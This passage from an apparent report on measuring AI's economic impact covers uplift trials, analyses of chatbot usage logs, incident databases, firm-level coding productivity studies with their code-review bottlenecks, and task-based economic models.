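The coin is fair and the estimate is correct for the eight tasks, but it does not apply to all the developer's work. In the trial, between 30% and 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding the kind of task in the example, which AI could finish in two hours instead of 20.

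The same thing happens with participants when those who expect the most from AI decline to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Some who did join failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Unlike the earlier problems, this one occurs after randomisation. If people abandon the hardest tasks in only one group, the two groups of tasks are no longer comparable, and even the estimate for the submitted tasks is biased.

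METR thinks the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, so the true saving may be far from 64%. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025. The time records also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

All this makes uplift harder to measure as AI becomes more useful. This is a particular problem for research on systemic risk, where the most interesting cases are those in which nearly everyone relies on the technology. The refusals may themselves be a sign of dependence, but they do not show whether a developer has lost the skill to work by hand or just finds it tedious. One participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

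### Three kinds of uplift

Some developers also told METR that they now chose different tasks because they had AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work.

Suppose an analyst used to spend four hours a day in meetings and four hours cleaning data. AI halves the cleaning time, so the old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The analyst uses the two spare hours to make charts that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Without AI, the new day's work would take 28 hours instead of eight, so uplift on the new tasks is 3.5. The value of the analyst's work has probably risen by much less than that, because the charts were not worth 20 hours to anyone before.

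A trial in which people list their tasks in advance might produce either of the first two figures, depending on whether they list the tasks they would have done without AI or the ones they do now that they have it. An economist would be seriously wrong to treat 3.5 as the growth in the analyst's output.

### Giving everyone the same task

Researchers can set the tasks instead of letting participants choose them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set tasks in computational reproducibility, which means rerunning the code behind a published paper to check that it gives the same results. On their benchmark, the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. In a small randomised trial with 20 papers from machine learning and social science, people working with an agent took less than half as long as people working alone.

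The real difference was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the person had finished, whereas every session with an agent ended in time. We don't know how long the unfinished sessions would have taken. Unlike in the medical trial, a very high benchmark score here went with a large benefit to users. One likely reason is that an agent can read the code and data directly, so it depends much less on what the user chooses to tell it.

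METR's latest design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, all participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

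This removes the main reason for refusing to take part, but the pilot measures the uplift of one model over another, so the 1.8 can't be compared with the 18% from the developer trial. To get the uplift over working without AI, METR would have to multiply the 1.8 by the uplift that Opus 4.6 provides on the same task, and measuring that again requires somebody to work without AI. The pilot also covers only one task, which is easier than most research for an agent to check, since it only has to time the program. METR published the result as a research note, a format it uses for unpolished work that has had less review.

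### Slow changes, other people and newer models

A participant in the medical trial dealt with at most two cases. Somebody who consults a chatbot every week for a year might learn what to tell it, or might stop noticing when it is wrong, and a single session can't show which. A loss of skill can even increase the benefit that a trial measures. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours with AI and two and a half without, a saving of 20%. After a year of relying on AI, the same developer needs three hours to do it by hand. A new trial would find a saving of 33%, although the developer is no faster with AI than before. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose using people's own abilities before they had AI as the baseline, which would reveal the loss.

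Trials also miss most effects on people outside them, and those effects can reverse the conclusion. For example, 200 freelancers, half of them using AI, might compete for 100 contracts. If the AI users win 60 contracts and the others win 40, a trial would correctly report that AI users win 50% more work. But if everyone had AI, there would still be only 100 contracts, and each group would presumably win 50. Health services could face a similar problem. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbots made people think their cases more urgent, but they recommend watching for this because many unnecessary visits could overwhelm a service. People who had never used a chatbot would then wait longer too. Assigning AI to whole hospitals or towns instead of individuals would capture some of these effects, but hardly any of those that spread across a national labour market.

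The models tested may also be old by the time a study is published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 studies and estimated how old the newest model in each was at publication. One study of medical reasoning appeared on 8 August 2025, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-5, with models that were at least 189 days old. Trials with people can take much longer. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, more than a year before publication, and the mammography trial enrolled its first patients in 2021.

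Repeating a trial with newer models is sometimes inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or roughly £3,000 for all 1,298, and their cases and lists of correct answers already exist. Staff time would cost extra, but a developer about to offer medical advice to millions of people could easily afford it. Trials that count interval cancers will remain slow however quickly the software improves, because these cancers take up to two years to appear.

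## Records of how deployed systems are used

A trial with a chatbot usually lasts a few hours and uses tasks that the researchers chose or approved. Developers have a much larger record, because every conversation with their chatbots passes through their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly publish statistics from these logs on what people choose to use AI for and how often.

### From one message to a percentage

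People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their employers and each other, so the companies have software sort the conversations instead of letting researchers read them. OpenAI explains its method in the guide to its Signals dataset. One of the guide's examples is the request "rewrite this HR complaint", which would go through five steps:

1. OpenAI samples the message from those that adults sent on personal ChatGPT accounts that month.
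2. Software removes names and other personal details.
3. A language model reads the message in the context of the conversation and answers fixed questions about it. It would class the request as work, as "doing" (rather than "asking" or "expressing"), and as editing text the user has supplied, which OpenAI counts under writing.
4. The model picks the closest work activity in O*NET, perhaps editing documents.
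5. OpenAI counts the messages in each category and adds a small random amount to each count before it publishes the shares.

The random amounts make it very hard to work out anything about a particular message from the published figures. They hardly affect the figures for large categories, but they make those for small groups, such as one topic in one US state, less precise. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI now samples a million messages a month, ten times as many as in its first release.

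Anthropic's tool, formerly called Clio, sorts whole conversations instead of single messages. In a pilot with outside researchers, a researcher wrote a question, such as what type of guidance the person wants, and Claude answered it for every conversation (Anthropic, 2026). The researcher saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. The tool can also group conversations by topics that nobody listed in advance, which Anthropic considers its main advantage over tests that look for known problems.

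The companies also use O*NET differently. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic matches conversations to specific tasks, while OpenAI and Microsoft match them to broader activities. Neither method identifies the user's occupation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* covers US users whose occupations the company knew. When generic work such as writing emails is excluded, 43.5% of their work messages concerned tasks that belong to a different occupation. For example, a shop owner's request for help with a lease would be counted as legal work. A list of each occupation's tasks could not have revealed this new use of AI.

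### Work and personal use

OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT found that the share of messages related to work fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI has since enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months. In the newest data, which Rijo analysed, the share fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Joining the two series would misleadingly suggest that work use had recovered since 2025.

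Writing used to be the most common use of ChatGPT, but its share fell from 34.1% to 21.4% over 27 months. Practical guidance is now the most common use, at 28.1%, and help with coding accounts for only 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). At work, Americans use ChatGPT most often to make decisions, which accounts for 21.6% of their work requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*).

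For the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February.

| | ChatGPT, September 2026 | Claude's chatbot, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Messages | Conversations |
| Work | 32.2% | About 46% |
| Other | 67.8% | 42% personal, 12% coursework |
| Computing | 4.6% (help with coding) | 35% (tasks from computing and mathematics jobs) |

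Part of the difference comes from whether the figures count conversations or messages. Suppose someone has one conversation about work, with two messages, and one about a holiday, with eight. Half of the conversations are about work, but only 20% of the messages are. The ChatGPT figures also leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

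The number of work messages sent to ChatGPT can rise even as their share of all messages falls. If the total number of messages grew by more than about 60% between July 2024 and September 2026, the number of work messages rose. For systemic risk, the number matters more than the share, because more use outside work doesn't reduce the number of errors the model makes at work.

In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) switched from weekly samples to continuous ones, and the results show how much the timing of a sample matters. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. We know that tax requests must have risen then, so the fact that the classification detected the rise is some reassurance about its accuracy.

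### Delegation and collaboration

Anthropic sorts conversations into five patterns and groups these into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands Claude a task with little further input. In augmentation, the user works on the task together with Claude, learns from it or has it check something. If the employee with the HR complaint replied "make it softer", the conversation would still count as automation.

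Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab asked its own questions about delegation as part of Anthropic's pilot. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. But in more than half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo, often legal or financial work. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

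People also delegate more in some products than in others. When someone writes a blog post with Claude's chatbot or its office agent, the typical conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical session for the same task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a single human prompt. People who move from chatbots to agents may therefore supervise less even if their tasks stay the same.

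Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate even more. In the March data, two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share of this traffic in three months: sales outreach, and monitoring markets and proposing trades. The growth in market work matters to anyone worried about correlated failure in finance, and no benchmark score could have revealed it.

Comparisons between countries depend on the product too. Anthropic found that Claude use became more concentrated, with the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounting for 48% of use, adjusted for population, up from 45%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a narrowing gap for ChatGPT, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rising most in the ranking of messages per person. The two findings are compatible, since the products have different users. However, a ranking is weak evidence of a narrowing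 gap, because a country can climb it while falling further behind the leaders. Anthropic has also found that people in poorer countries tend to use Claude in more automated ways, even when their mix of tasks is similar.

### Observed exposure

In March 2026 Anthropic used its logs to compare what AI could do in each occupation with what people use it for. The estimate of what AI could do comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who scored a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, counts a feasible task only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use counts in full and augmentation counts half. The measure weights each task by its share of working time.

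A hypothetical clerk spends 50% of the day entering data, 30% writing to customers and 20% on the phone. If Claude enters the data automatically, helps with the letters and has no recorded use for the calls, the clerk's observed exposure is 50 + 15 + 0 = 65%, because tasks Claude only helps with count at half weight.

Observed exposure is much lower than theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematics, the theoretical figure is 94% and the observed figure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers are at 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which a model could in theory speed up but which never appeared in the logs. Legal limits, special software or the need for a human check could each explain such a gap.

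Some of the 61-point gap comes from how the measure is scored. A job in which people used Claude for every task, but always collaboratively, would score only 50%. Tasks that people give to ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot do not count. The theoretical ratings reflect what models could do in early 2023, so they may be too low for current ones. A task counts as covered once its use passes a threshold, however many programmers still do it by hand, so the programmers' 75% is not the share of programming that AI does. The direction of the gap seems secure, but its size is uncertain. The measure will be most useful for tracking change in the same occupations over several years.

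### After the conversation ends

The log of the HR complaint ends with the new text. The log doesn't show whether the employee sent the complaint, whether the company took it seriously, or whether the employee would have written a better one alone.

Anthropic has tried to measure outcomes more directly by asking Claude whether each conversation succeeded. By this measure, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or about 4 points after adjusting for task, model and country. The experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who found it useless will have stopped using it, so they are missing from that group. The Oxford medical trial also shows a more basic problem with the measure, which is that a conversation in which the model names the right illness looks like a success even if the user then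 ignores the diagnosis.

Anthropic had to interview people to learn about the consequences of Claude's use, because chat logs don't show, for example, that a firm decided not to advertise a job. In *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

One company's logs also can't distinguish a person who has given up AI from one who has switched to a competitor. Logs from a single product have the same limitation. Coding has been moving from Claude's chatbot to Claude Code, so someone who saw only the chatbot's records might think programmers were losing interest.

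### Who checks the figures

In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. The companies choose the questions, the categories and the results they release, and they use their own models to sort the data.

It is not always clear which results would serve a company's interests. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) points out that the shift to personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business, while the company also wants business customers, who might prefer to hear the opposite. Anthropic reported reduced hiring among its own clients, which is unlikely to be good publicity. It also reported that the people who delegate most to Claude are the most optimistic about their jobs, though it acknowledged that enthusiasts may simply delegate more.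 Selective reporting seems a greater danger than invented numbers, because a company can publish only accurate figures without ever studying how often its product gives harmful advice.

Anthropic's pilot addressed part of this problem by letting three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each design a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings. But the researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not check whether Claude had sorted them correctly. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

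An auditor could estimate the error rate from a fairly small sample. If 400 users each let the auditor read one conversation, and Claude had misclassified 10% of those conversations, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the estimate could be biased, but it would still be better than having none.

Public collections allow this kind of checking, but they are older or less typical. The AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, combines 24,521 conversations with 52 models, all collected with users' consent. WildChat's original release has over a million conversations, but *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) notes that they date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers can still use such data to study questions that the companies have not. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*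 (2026) examined how often people question or dispute a chatbot's claims, using 368,644 replies from WildChat and publicly shared chats. These records show only that a user asked for support for a claim, not whether the check caught an error.

### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm rather than records of conversations. The AI Incident Database gathers news articles and other public reports and groups them by event. The OECD's incident monitor finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. Both cover many companies and include harm that happens after a conversation ends. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer would probably have looked like a helpful reply to a simple question in the chat log.

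Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from a database of reported incidents, because it leaves out successful uses and unreported harms. For example, a chatbot and a hiring tool might each handle ten million cases a year. The chatbot harms 100 people, and journalists report 20 of these cases because the transcripts are startling. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, most of whom never find out why, so journalists report only ten. The database would make the chatbot look twice as dangerous, even though the hiring tool harms ten times as many people.

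An increase in incident reports is ambiguous, since it could come from worse systems, more users or more interested journalists. Gradual effects such as loss of skill hardly appear in the reports, because they have no date and often no obvious victim. But a single well-documented incident shows that a failure can happen, and testers can then look for it in other systems. A cluster of similar reports about products from different companies could also be an early sign that the products share a faulty model.

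### Choosing measures from the context of use

The contents of logs and incident databases depend on what a product happens to store or what somebody happened to report. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that organisations establish what they need to know about a system in their own setting before choosing measures. They call this context specification.

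In one example, a publicly owned railway operator with 1,000 employees wants AI to help it hire controllers. The system ranks applicants, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about them. Evaluators start by interviewing recruiters and managers and studying how hiring works now. They then turn the concerns they hear into defined qualities. For instance, the concern that staff may be losing critical skills becomes "over-reliance", and the concern that the tool may create rework becomes "productivity".

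Next they describe how the system could produce each effect. A recruiter with too many applications might read only those at the top of the list, so the order could determine who gets an interview even if the recruiter formally makes every decision. Finally, they work out which questions they can answer from the model's outputs and which require watching people at work. For example, neither the tool's accuracy nor its chat logs would show over-reliance, so the railway might ask recruiters every six months to rank a few applicants without the tool and see whether their judgement gets worse.

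Holmes and colleagues use the railway to illustrate the method, so the example is not evidence that organisations make better decisions by following it. The method also takes time and skills that a small firm may not have. Research on systemic risk is harder because measures that suit one employer may not be comparable with those of others. If 500 employers each define over-reliance in their own way, researchers cannot combine the results. A few common measures, such as hours of rework or performance without the tool, would let researchers compare employers while each employer still studied its own concerns.

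## Company records of output

Software companies keep records of their work until the product reaches customers, whereas a chat log ends with the model's last answer. Engineers save their code in small steps called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they submit it as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the product. Planning software then records when the company finished the task. Researchers can use these records to estimate how much of a gain in coding speed carries through each stage to the finished product.

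### Before and after adoption at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track the work of engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, which makes it possible to estimate its effect.

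Suppose one firm starts using a coding agent in March, and the number of tasks it finishes each month rises from 100 to 115. Over the same period, another firm that has no agent yet goes from 100 to 110. The increase of 10 tasks that they share presumably has some other cause, so the agent's estimated effect is the remaining five tasks, or 5%. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It assumes that the two groups of firms would have developed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which should have little to do with growth. That is plausible, although a firm about to expand might also hurry the approvals. This would make AI look more useful than it is, so it can't explain why they found so little extra output.

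AI assistants, which suggest code while an engineer works, increased commits by 9% and had no statistically significant effect on lines of code or pull requests. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. However, the numbers of finished tasks and completed projects rose only slightly, and neither rise was statistically significant. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, so at most about half of the 23% gain in pull requests carried over to output, and possibly none did. Counting tasks would miss growth in output if the tasks had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and the average predicted time did not change.

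They attribute the agents' low pass-through to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. More code could explain the longer reviews, but the larger share of changes needing revision suggests that the code also needed more correction, unless reviewers had become stricter.

The study found no measurable effect on jobs. For agents, it rules out an average fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, but firms could have lost up to 13 of every 100 engineers without the study detecting it. Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November to cover 655 firms and data up to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) considers the new version further evidence that developers can't read code as fast as AI helps produce it.

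### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and becomes twice as fast, the project takes 70 + 15 = 85% as long as before. The whole project is therefore 1/0.85, or about 1.18 times, as fast. For an activity that takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the formula is

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times, as fast.

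This assumes that everything else takes as long as before, which was not the case for review at the firms with agents. Suppose a 100-day project includes 30 days of coding and 10 days of review. If coding falls to 15 days but review rises to 20, the project takes 95 days, a speed-up of only 1.05. If review rises to 25 days, there is no saving.

A company with many projects also has a limited capacity for review. Suppose its developers submit nine changes a week and its reviewers can handle ten. If the developers submit 18 with AI, the company still completes only ten, so output rises by 11% while the queue grows by eight changes every week. Something similar seems to have happened at the software company Assembled, according to its chief technology officer. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that engineers felt much faster with agents, but the company merged only slightly more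 changes, and the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16.

O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes the same pattern in 28 million automated build-and-test runs from CircleCI. Developers were very active in the copies of the code where they try out changes, but activity on the main version was flat or falling.

### From lines of code to downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with others who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many developers now use AI without leaving a public trace. The study covers autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone. Together, the three led to 180% more commits, 50% more projects worked on and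 30% more releases, which are numbered versions of a program for others to use.

The 180% is an average of individual percentage changes, so it doesn't mean that total output nearly tripled. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from one commit a week to two and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The difference matters here because, with supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. A company of busy full-time engineers should expect a gain closer to 62%.

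People may also adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who paid for a GitHub subscription without AI features. Their activity rose briefly and then returned to normal. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI programming tool, kept a gain of 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents.

Autocomplete gives the clearest view of pass-through because it helps only with writing lines of code. Demirer and colleagues model each later stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort needed to turn it into something larger. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the later stage produces

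[θ × A^r + (1 − θ)]^(1/r) times as much, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ describes how much the later stage depends on the earlier one, and σ describes how easily extra material can replace human effort. The best-fitting values were θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give r = −3. The second row below shows the results of applying the formula stage by stage, starting from the measured rise in lines of code.

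| Effect of autocomplete | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Formula | starting value | 55% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

Under these values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase output at the next stage by at most 59%. The model fits well, but the researchers chose two values to match five measurements and describe the model as highly stylised. It is stronger evidence that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other than that the limit is exactly 59%.

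Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use the additional software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the agents of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's app store and the Chrome extension store also recovered or grew. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or, for Apple, ratings, did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

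They conclude that the extra apps did not give people noticeably better matches for their tastes, since more of them would then have found at least a small audience. This goes a little too far, because the share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, and their *number* would still have risen if launches grew by more than half. The flat total is stronger evidence that the new apps have not increased software use. Many of them may be poor, or good ones may be going unnoticed, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

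### A company that doubled its submissions

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the company. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

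He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with co-workers in the same month. They estimate from this that AI adoption and use raised a developer's submissions by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so they can't tell how much of it came from AI. Two alternative methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

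The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer code is not necessarily more useful, since agents tend to write verbose code. But feature work and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance, so there is little sign that developers met the target with trivial changes.

Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times what it had been, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by automating review, and by the end AI reviewers checked about 84% of pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

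The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The number of reversals still grew because developers made more changes. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers reverse only changes in which they notice faults, and they may notice fewer with less human review. If companies use the same model to write and check their code, the faults it misses could cause correlated failures, a risk the study did not examine.

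### Whether the three studies conflict

The studies measure different stages of production, but they also disagree about the size of the gain at the same stage.

| | Increase in pull requests | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, firms adopting agents | 23% | No significant rise in finished tasks; more than 12% ruled out |
| Demirer and colleagues, developers adopting all three kinds of tool | About 150% | 30% more releases |
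| He and colleagues, one company | About 50% to 109% | Not measured |

Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as having adopted agents, even if many of its engineers rarely use them. Demirer and colleagues follow individual adopters and give an occasional hobbyist the same weight as a full-time professional. The company in the third study paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. These differences could plausibly explain much of the spread in the first column.

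The results for finished output are easier to reconcile. Supervised agents alone increased releases by about 20%. If half the engineers at a typical adopting firm used them and gained that much, the firm's output would rise by 10%, which is within the 12% limit. The study by He and colleagues counts changes, not finished products, so the doubling it reports is compatible with low pass-through and does not mean customers receive twice as much.

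### A lasting limit or a delay

Low pass-through from coding tools to output may last if the remaining work depends on human judgement that companies can't easily replace. Someone has to decide what to build and take responsibility for it, and customers have limited time for new apps. If so, better coding tools would mostly increase the amount of work waiting for the same people.

The other reading is that firms need time to reorganise. He and colleagues compare their case with the spread of computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought gains only after firms had changed how they worked. In their study, the gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. When the first version of Chen and Stratton's paper came out, Jellyfish suggested that it might be too early to see effects on business results. Newer tools also help with later stages of the work. Releases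 rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 20% with supervised agents. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

It is less clear what would end such a delay. He and colleagues link the growing gain to developers' accumulated use of AI, and found no additional gain for AI users after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5, and credit better models more than practice. The first study had few developers left who did not use AI to serve as a comparison, so it could easily have missed an effect of new models. If practice drives the gains, pass-through could rise even without further technical progress.

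Later records could help distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could take a single month, so that all firms have access to the same models, and compare firms that adopted agents two years earlier with similar firms that adopted them six months earlier. If the problem is delay, the early adopters should finish more tasks per engineer, and their review times should have come back down. If the limit is lasting, they should write more code but finish about as many tasks as the later adopters.

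Such a comparison would also need data on outages and security faults, because a firm can increase its output by checking its software less. Sales or usage data would show whether customers wanted the extra software. A company could measure the effect of automated approval more clearly by randomly choosing which teams may use it and tracking faults in their software for a year.

For now, delay seems the better explanation for the review bottleneck, since companies are already changing how they review code. Assembled, for example, built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. A shortage of customers' attention is harder to fix, because a company can't give its customers more time by reorganising.

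### How far software resembles other work

Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply elsewhere, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. Software companies can also test much of their work automatically, copy it at almost no cost and reverse many mistakes within minutes. They can therefore relax human review more safely than a hospital or an audit firm, where a qualified person may have to sign off every case. Review could remain a bottleneck there for much longer. By contrast, a freelance translator who sends work straight to a client has no internal queue, so more of the time saved could turn into finished translations if there is enough demand.

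Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. Unlike the new apps, many of these books found small audiences, and together they gave readers a real benefit.

Software companies keep more detailed records than most other employers. A law firm may know how many hours its staff billed, but not how long a draft contract waited for a partner to read it. If AI helped junior lawyers write twice as many drafts, the firm might see only that its partners were busier and its income had hardly changed.

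## Economic models and national statistics

Most firms don't keep the records needed to measure AI's effect on their output, so economists can't add up these effects across a country. Instead, they calculate a national total from estimates about tasks, or look for an overall effect in national surveys and payroll data.

### Exposure and the task-based model

Bottom-up estimates of AI's economic effect start with exposure scores, such as the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Anthropic compared with its logs. *Self-building benchmarks* (Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) summarises the results of those ratings. Language models alone could affect more than half of the tasks in only 1.8% of US occupations. The share rose to almost 50% when the extra software that companies were likely to build around the models was included. Nearly all of the higher estimate therefore depended on a guess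 about future products.

A rater assigns an exposure score by judging a one-line description of a task, without any model attempting it. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler tried to test models on such tasks with exams. They took 2,058 core tasks from business, computing and management jobs and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which ones a model could be tested on using text alone. Only 149 qualified, or 7%. Claude also wrote the exams, the answer keys and the scoring programs. The leading models of the time had median scores of 65% to 79%. Even if the exams are sound, an economist who replaced exposure scores with these results would have no data on the other 93% of tasks.

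Exposure describes what AI could do, while the task-based model deals with what firms would choose to do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that the model treats production as a set of tasks and assumes that firms give each one to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk costs $4 per insurance claim, while an AI system costs $1 per claim plus $2 for someone to check the result. The firm switches to the AI system. If checking costs $3.50, the firm keeps the clerk, although the system's benchmark score is the same in both cases.

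Switching reduces the need for clerks, unless demand for the cheaper insurance grows enough or firms create new tasks for people.

The model also implies that automation saves a firm almost nothing at first, because the firm switches when the machine becomes slightly cheaper than the worker. The savings grow later because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that US private businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated after that year. They used ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic". A different assumption about how tasks combine lowers the figure to 57%.

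### Multiplying three inputs

For a rough total, economists multiply three numbers:

gain ≈ share of costs in exposed tasks × share of those tasks where firms adopt AI × saving on each

If tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of an economy's costs, firms adopt AI for a quarter of that work, and AI cuts costs there by 30%, the gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 1.5%. This calculation is based on Hulten's theorem. It works best for small changes and assumes that people put the freed time and money to other valuable uses.

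Somebody impressed by benchmark progress could raise any of the inputs.

| Change | Exposed | Adopted | Saving | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.5% |
| New tests for agents persuade raters to count more tasks | 40% | 25% | 30% | 3% |
| A benchmark score of 80% replaces the saving | 20% | 25% | 80% | 4% |
| Firms adopt AI for most tasks it can do | 20% | 75% | 30% | 4.5% |
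| All three changes | 40% | 75% | 80% | 24% |

The last total is 16 times the first. Only the change in exposure is closely related to what benchmarks measure. As in the GDPval calculation, people have to check the answers and redo the bad ones, so the share of time saved is lower than the success rate. If checking takes half as long as doing the job by hand, a success rate of 80% saves only 30% of the time. Adoption depends on prices, laws and habits, which tests of models don't include.

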